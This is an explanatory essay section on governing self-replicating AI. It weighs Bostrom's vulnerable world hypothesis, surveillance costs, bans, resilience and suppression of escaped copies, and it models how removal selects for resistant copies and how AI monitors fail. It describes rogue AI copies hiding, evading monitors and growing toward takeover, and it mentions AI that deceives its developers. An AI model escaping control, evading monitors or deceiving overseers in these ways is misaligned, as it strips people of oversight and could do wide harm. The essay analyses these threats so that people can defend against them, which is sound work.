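Stopping every launch of a self-replicating AI would avoid the need for clean-up, which gets much harder as copies spread. To do that permanently, governments would probably have to monitor what people run on their own computers. That monitoring might be justified if a single escaped copy could cause a catastrophe. For the models people can download today, securing devices and keeping rogue copies scarce looks like a better aim, though more capable models could change that.

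### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method, and confiscation would fail because the materials are everywhere. Punishment would not deter the few people who would destroy a city whatever happened to them. If one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 of them today.

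The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

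Bostrom considers four possible solutions. Halting all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing particularly dangerous work makes sense. Changing people's motives would achieve little. Halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows whether a disaster would take one such person or thousands. The other two are policing good enough to stop almost every attempt in advance, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate.

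Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers look at anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person per year, the total for today's population would be more than $1.1 trillion a year.

### Does replication fit the hypothesis?

The argument needs several premises, and replication meets only some of them.

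| Premise | Does it hold for self-copying AI? |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody can withdraw the technology | yes, for published weights |
| The materials are everywhere | yes, for small models; no, for the strongest |
| Some people will misuse it whatever the penalty | almost certainly |
| Misuse could devastate civilisation | not shown for today's models |
| Defences can't keep the damage tolerable | unknown |
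| Narrower measures would not be enough | doubtful today |

The fourth premise matters most. NotPetya, often called the most destructive cyberattack so far, spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. That was roughly 1/8,000 of the world's output that year. A lineage would have to do about 4,000 times as much damage every year for more than a decade to meet Bostrom's definition by economic damage alone. A lineage that could disable power grids or help someone make a pathogen might meet the definition, but none of the replication experiments tested such abilities.

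No AI company has yet lost a model in this way, either. *On the Loose* points out that in the Hugging Face break-in, the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. OpenAI could still have ended the attack by finding those computers and switching them off.

In Bostrom's terms, self-copying AI currently looks like a grey ball that could darken. Part of the problem needs much less policing than the bomb example suggests. Bostrom describes a separate kind of vulnerability, resembling climate change, in which many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful. Publishing capable model weights fits this pattern because each developer gains and each release adds a little risk. Governments can see who publishes a model without putting cameras in homes, so they need surveillance less than they need rules that developers in every country follow.

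The Panopticon would also miss much of the danger. A camera might record someone launching an agent, but it wouldn't record the agent's copies moving between servers, and an accident at an AI company could look like ordinary work. Governments that relied on surveillance to prevent replication would need software to monitor the computers themselves.

### The costs of watching every machine

If such software ran on all 25 billion or so connected devices and wrongly flagged only one in a million each day, it would produce 25,000 false alarms a day. If 1,000 devices had real copies and the software found 900 of them, more than 96% of that day's alarms would be false. Investigators could handle that number, but they would need the power to search many innocent people's computers.

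Governments could use the same power for other purposes. In 2021, a group of news organisations reported that governments had used Pegasus, spyware sold for fighting crime and terrorism, against journalists and activists. A worldwide system would be more dangerous because people couldn't escape it by moving to another country. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

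The chance of that happening adds up over time, just as the chance of a failure does. Suppose universal monitoring cut the annual chance of a failure from 1% to 0.1% but brought a 0.2% annual chance of a lasting dictatorship. Over a century, the chance of a failure would fall from 63% to 10%, and the chance of a dictatorship would be 18%. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would accept that trade, but someone who expected a lineage to be about as harmful as a large botnet would not. If the monitoring lasted only 20 years, the chance of a dictatorship would be about 4%.

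A monitoring system would also be an attractive target. Software that can inspect and delete programs on billions of devices could probably install them too, so a lineage that captured it would gain all of those devices at once. In 2020, investigators found that spies had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and that about 18,000 customers had installed the update. Mistakes can spread the same way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

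Finally, permanent prevention would restrict open computing, the freedom to write a program and run it without anyone's approval. Linus Torvalds was a 21-year-old student when he released the first version of Linux, which now runs most web servers. If computers ran only approved software, people like Torvalds would have to persuade an official before they had anything to show. Researchers who test AI models independently would also need permission, perhaps from the companies or governments whose claims they wanted to check.

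#### What Bostrom does and doesn't claim

Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks nobody should confidently reject it. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance because they are already well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He suggests starting with partial fixes where a black ball seems most likely, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

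Bostrom argues for acting early because a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression that someone would only need to switch on. Requiring several independent parties to approve each use would lower the risk of abuse, if those parties stayed independent.

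In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The timing argument is also weaker for replication than for a sudden discovery, because the experiments of 2026 showed the risk while the copies are still slow and succeed only against easy targets. Governments therefore have some time, though perhaps not much, to try narrower measures first.

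### Prohibition, a temporary ban or resilience

Müller and colleagues are the clearest advocates of permanent prohibition, since they want complete human control over AI reproduction. They argue that when experts' fears include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. But a permanent worldwide dictatorship is also among the worst possible outcomes, so this rule can't determine how much surveillance to accept. The version of the precautionary principle they quote calls for "cost-effective measures", which leaves the cost of control open to argument.

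In *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre proposes forbidding systems that replicate and evolve, but he hopes to avoid mass surveillance. His plan relies on limits built into AI chips, which only a few companies make. It would cap the speed of any AI system at 10^20 operations per second. A copy of the small Qwen model producing 50 tokens a second needs about 2.7 × 10^12 operations per second, so about 37 million copies could work together as one system before reaching the cap. Aguirre accepts that the caps will become harder to maintain as chips improve, and will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, eventually even single GPUs. The plan would then lose much of its advantage over surveillance.

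A permanent law against launching self-copying agents would be much less burdensome than guaranteeing that nobody ever launches one. Every country prohibits murder, but murders still happen. A law against launching these agents would let police act early and would discourage companies from taking chances. It would become burdensome only if governments tried to enforce it perfectly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a strict but temporary ban on developing superintelligence. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* (If Anyone Builds It), they predict that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or that somebody would get around the ban. They guess that holding the world at its present level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". During the ban, they would use biotechnology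 to make people more intelligent, so that future researchers could build superintelligence safely at the first attempt.

This is a more realistic aim than a permanent ban on AI progress, but it suits superintelligence better than replication. A ban on superintelligence could end once researchers knew how to build it safely. A ban on self-copying agents could not end until defences could cope with them, because knowing how to build a safe agent would not stop someone else from launching a dangerous one.

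A pause could even weaken defenders for a while. They currently benefit from closed models that are some months ahead of public ones. If companies stopped improving the best models while others kept compressing and refining smaller ones, that lead would shrink. The pause also would not constrain a lineage that was already loose. For the pause to leave defenders better off, governments would have to use the time to improve security and extend the pause to cover work on small models.

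Resilience means making devices and institutions hard to exploit, so that an escape does little harm. Buterin, who criticised the Automaton project, promotes a version of this called d/acc (defensive acceleration). Bostrom supports the related principle that society should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. A vulnerability closes when people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage, even if the dangerous technology still exists.

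The best argument for resilience is that it works no matter who launched the agent and doesn't depend on rivals keeping their promises. A bank that requires a second employee to confirm large payments is better protected from both ordinary fraud and a persuasive AI. Resilience is also cheaper than the Panopticon. If securing or replacing the 20 billion household and industrial devices on the internet cost $20 each, the total would be $400 billion, about what the Panopticon would cost in four months, though people would have to repeat some of the work as devices aged. The main weakness is that the owners of neglected devices have little reason to pay, because most of the harm falls on others.

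### Could people live with a few rogue copies?

Suppression means managing rogue copies as a lasting nuisance, as companies and police already do with malware, without expecting to eradicate them. The best argument that this could work for AI comes from *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, which points out that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, tasks that interfere with one another. For example, large training runs attract attention, but an AI that avoids them falls behind its rivals.

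Suppression is tolerable only if no single copy can do enormous harm. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a war game in which the players unplugged every server in the world after an AI escaped. This took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. The players agreed that they had lost. A game shows only what its players believe, but the reasoning is sound, because if one copy is dangerous enough, the world is still in danger after a 99.9% reduction in the number of copies. A copy doesn't have to be brilliant to do harm. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of animals far more complex than itself.

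The copies' share of the world's computing power also has to stay small. It would at present if they were confined to cheap devices, because even millions of TV boxes together have little computing power. But a lineage can download each new open-weight model that fits its hardware instead of training its own successors. Its abilities could therefore rise along with those of public models, without expensive training that could reveal it.

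Cooperation among the copies could make a stable population unstable. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the critical size above which a cooperating group grows is

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a tested group of N_ref agents, and p_crit is the success rate at which new copies just replace losses. β (beta) measures the benefit of cooperation. Each doubling of the group multiplies its failure rate by 2^(−β). The first row below is the paper's example, with N_ref at 16 and β at 0.035, so doubling the group prevents only about 2.4% of failures. The other rows each change one number.

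| Situation | p_ref | p_crit | Critical size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 10% | 20% | 463 |
| More capable agents | 15% | 20% | 90 |
| Defenders remove copies a quarter faster | 10% | 25% | about 2,900 |

A suppressed population of 300 copies would shrink in the first case, but it would start to grow if the copies downloaded a better model, as in the second case. Defenders would therefore have to keep the population well below the critical size. The formula assumes that the agents share their discoveries freely. Copies that avoid contact to stay hidden would cooperate less, which is another way hiding would hold a lineage back.

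### How removal changes the survivors

The evolutionary argument against suppression is that removing copies changes which ones are left. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, unless control is perfect, it selects most strongly for traits that help AI systems escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose a lineage has 10,000 copies. Defenders have reduced the reproduction number of ordinary copies to 0.8, but ten copies have a change that raises theirs to 1.1.

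| Generation | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,073 | 26 | 1,099 |
| 25 | 38 | 108 | 146 |
| 50 | 0 | 1,174 | 1,174 |
| 73 | 0 | 10,512 | 10,512 |

After 25 generations the campaign has cut the total by more than 98%, but about three quarters of the survivors are resistant, and the method can no longer stop them. Officials who watched only the total might think the campaign had succeeded and cut its budget at the wrong time. Cadotte proves a related result, that a population can exceed a safety limit even if no agent in it changes its behaviour, because the riskier kind leaves more descendants and becomes common.

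Doctors reduce this problem by giving several drugs at once. If one AI copy in 1,000 resists any given defence, and resistance to each defence is independent, only one in a billion resists three. This approach may work less well against AI agents than against bacteria, because agents can adapt on purpose.

Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that evolution doesn't have to make AI selfish. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for, and people can breed AI systems to be docile, as they did with dogs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise expects people to decide, at least at first, which AI systems get computing resources and so which lineages grow. This argument is a good reply to the claim that all AI development leads to selfish machines, but it doesn't help with suppressing escaped copies,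 because nobody chooses which of them reproduce. Boudry agrees that this feral case could be dangerous.

Even authorised breeding of AI systems may be less safe than animal breeding was. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that farmers mostly selected for traits that did not affect their control of the animals, while AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive its developers.

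Defenders can influence selection too. *Evolvable AI*, the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that began the exchange with Boudry, proposes changing the pressures on AI systems so that deception gives them no advantage. This is difficult with escaped copies. If defenders removed the most destructive copies first, milder ones might spread in their place, but so might copies that did the same damage less noticeably.

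Suppression is therefore a reasonable way to deal with weak, slow copies on cheap devices, as long as defenders check both how many copies survive and what those copies can do. It is a poor plan for copies that can get into large data centres or do serious harm on their own.

### Could AI systems do the watching?

People could not inspect billions of machines, so any permanent monitoring would rely heavily on AI. AI systems could work around the clock and read far more network records than human analysts. But the monitoring would then work only as long as those systems stayed reliable.

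Like other safeguards, monitors can fail together. If two monitors each miss 10% of copies and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of copies would get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared weakness, about 5% would get past both, and adding a third monitor with the same weakness would barely help.

Replacing the monitors is a harder problem because they would need regular upgrades to keep up with the agents they monitor, and each new version might have a flaw that its testers missed. Even if each yearly upgrade had only a 1% chance of being flawed, there would more likely than not be at least one flawed upgrade in a century.

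Developers could avoid trusting a powerful monitor by having a weaker model that people already trust check a stronger one, as Cadotte describes. That works only while the weaker model can understand what it is checking. Cadotte also cites 2013 work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on AI systems that build their own successors. They found that a formal system has difficulty proving that a successor as strong as itself is trustworthy. In practice, developers would rely on tests instead of proofs, but tests can miss rare failures.

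EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* models this contest. People and cooperative AI systems develop monitoring tools, but they also accidentally produce some uncooperative AI, which makes more of itself and gets better at evading the monitors. With the researchers' best guesses for the inputs, uncooperative AI ends up doing about 25% of AI work, and small changes in those inputs lead to a complete takeover. The inputs are very uncertain, so the 25% isn't a reliable forecast. A companion EleutherAI piece, *Dynamical models of AI governability*, sets the threshold for high risk at a 10% share, which it calls somewhat arbitrary. It also finds that the amount of misbehaviour people observe often differs only slightly between good futures and bad ones, so a year with little observed misbehaviour might mean that monitoring was working or that it had begun to miss things.

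The researchers' most practical suggestion is to retest old models with each new generation of auditing tools. If the new tools keep finding misbehaviour that earlier audits missed, today's audits are probably missing some too. If they stop finding more, that suggests most of it has been found. Retesting requires developers to keep the weights of old models, which gives thieves more files to steal.

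The monitors' powers matter as much as their accuracy. An AI that could copy itself onto any machine and delete what it found there would be close to the thing it was meant to prevent, and one bad upgrade could turn it into a runaway replicator. It would be safer to let monitors read records and raise alarms, while a person approved each removal. If approval took an hour, a lineage that doubles every three days would grow by only about 1% in that time, but one that doubles every hour would be twice as large.
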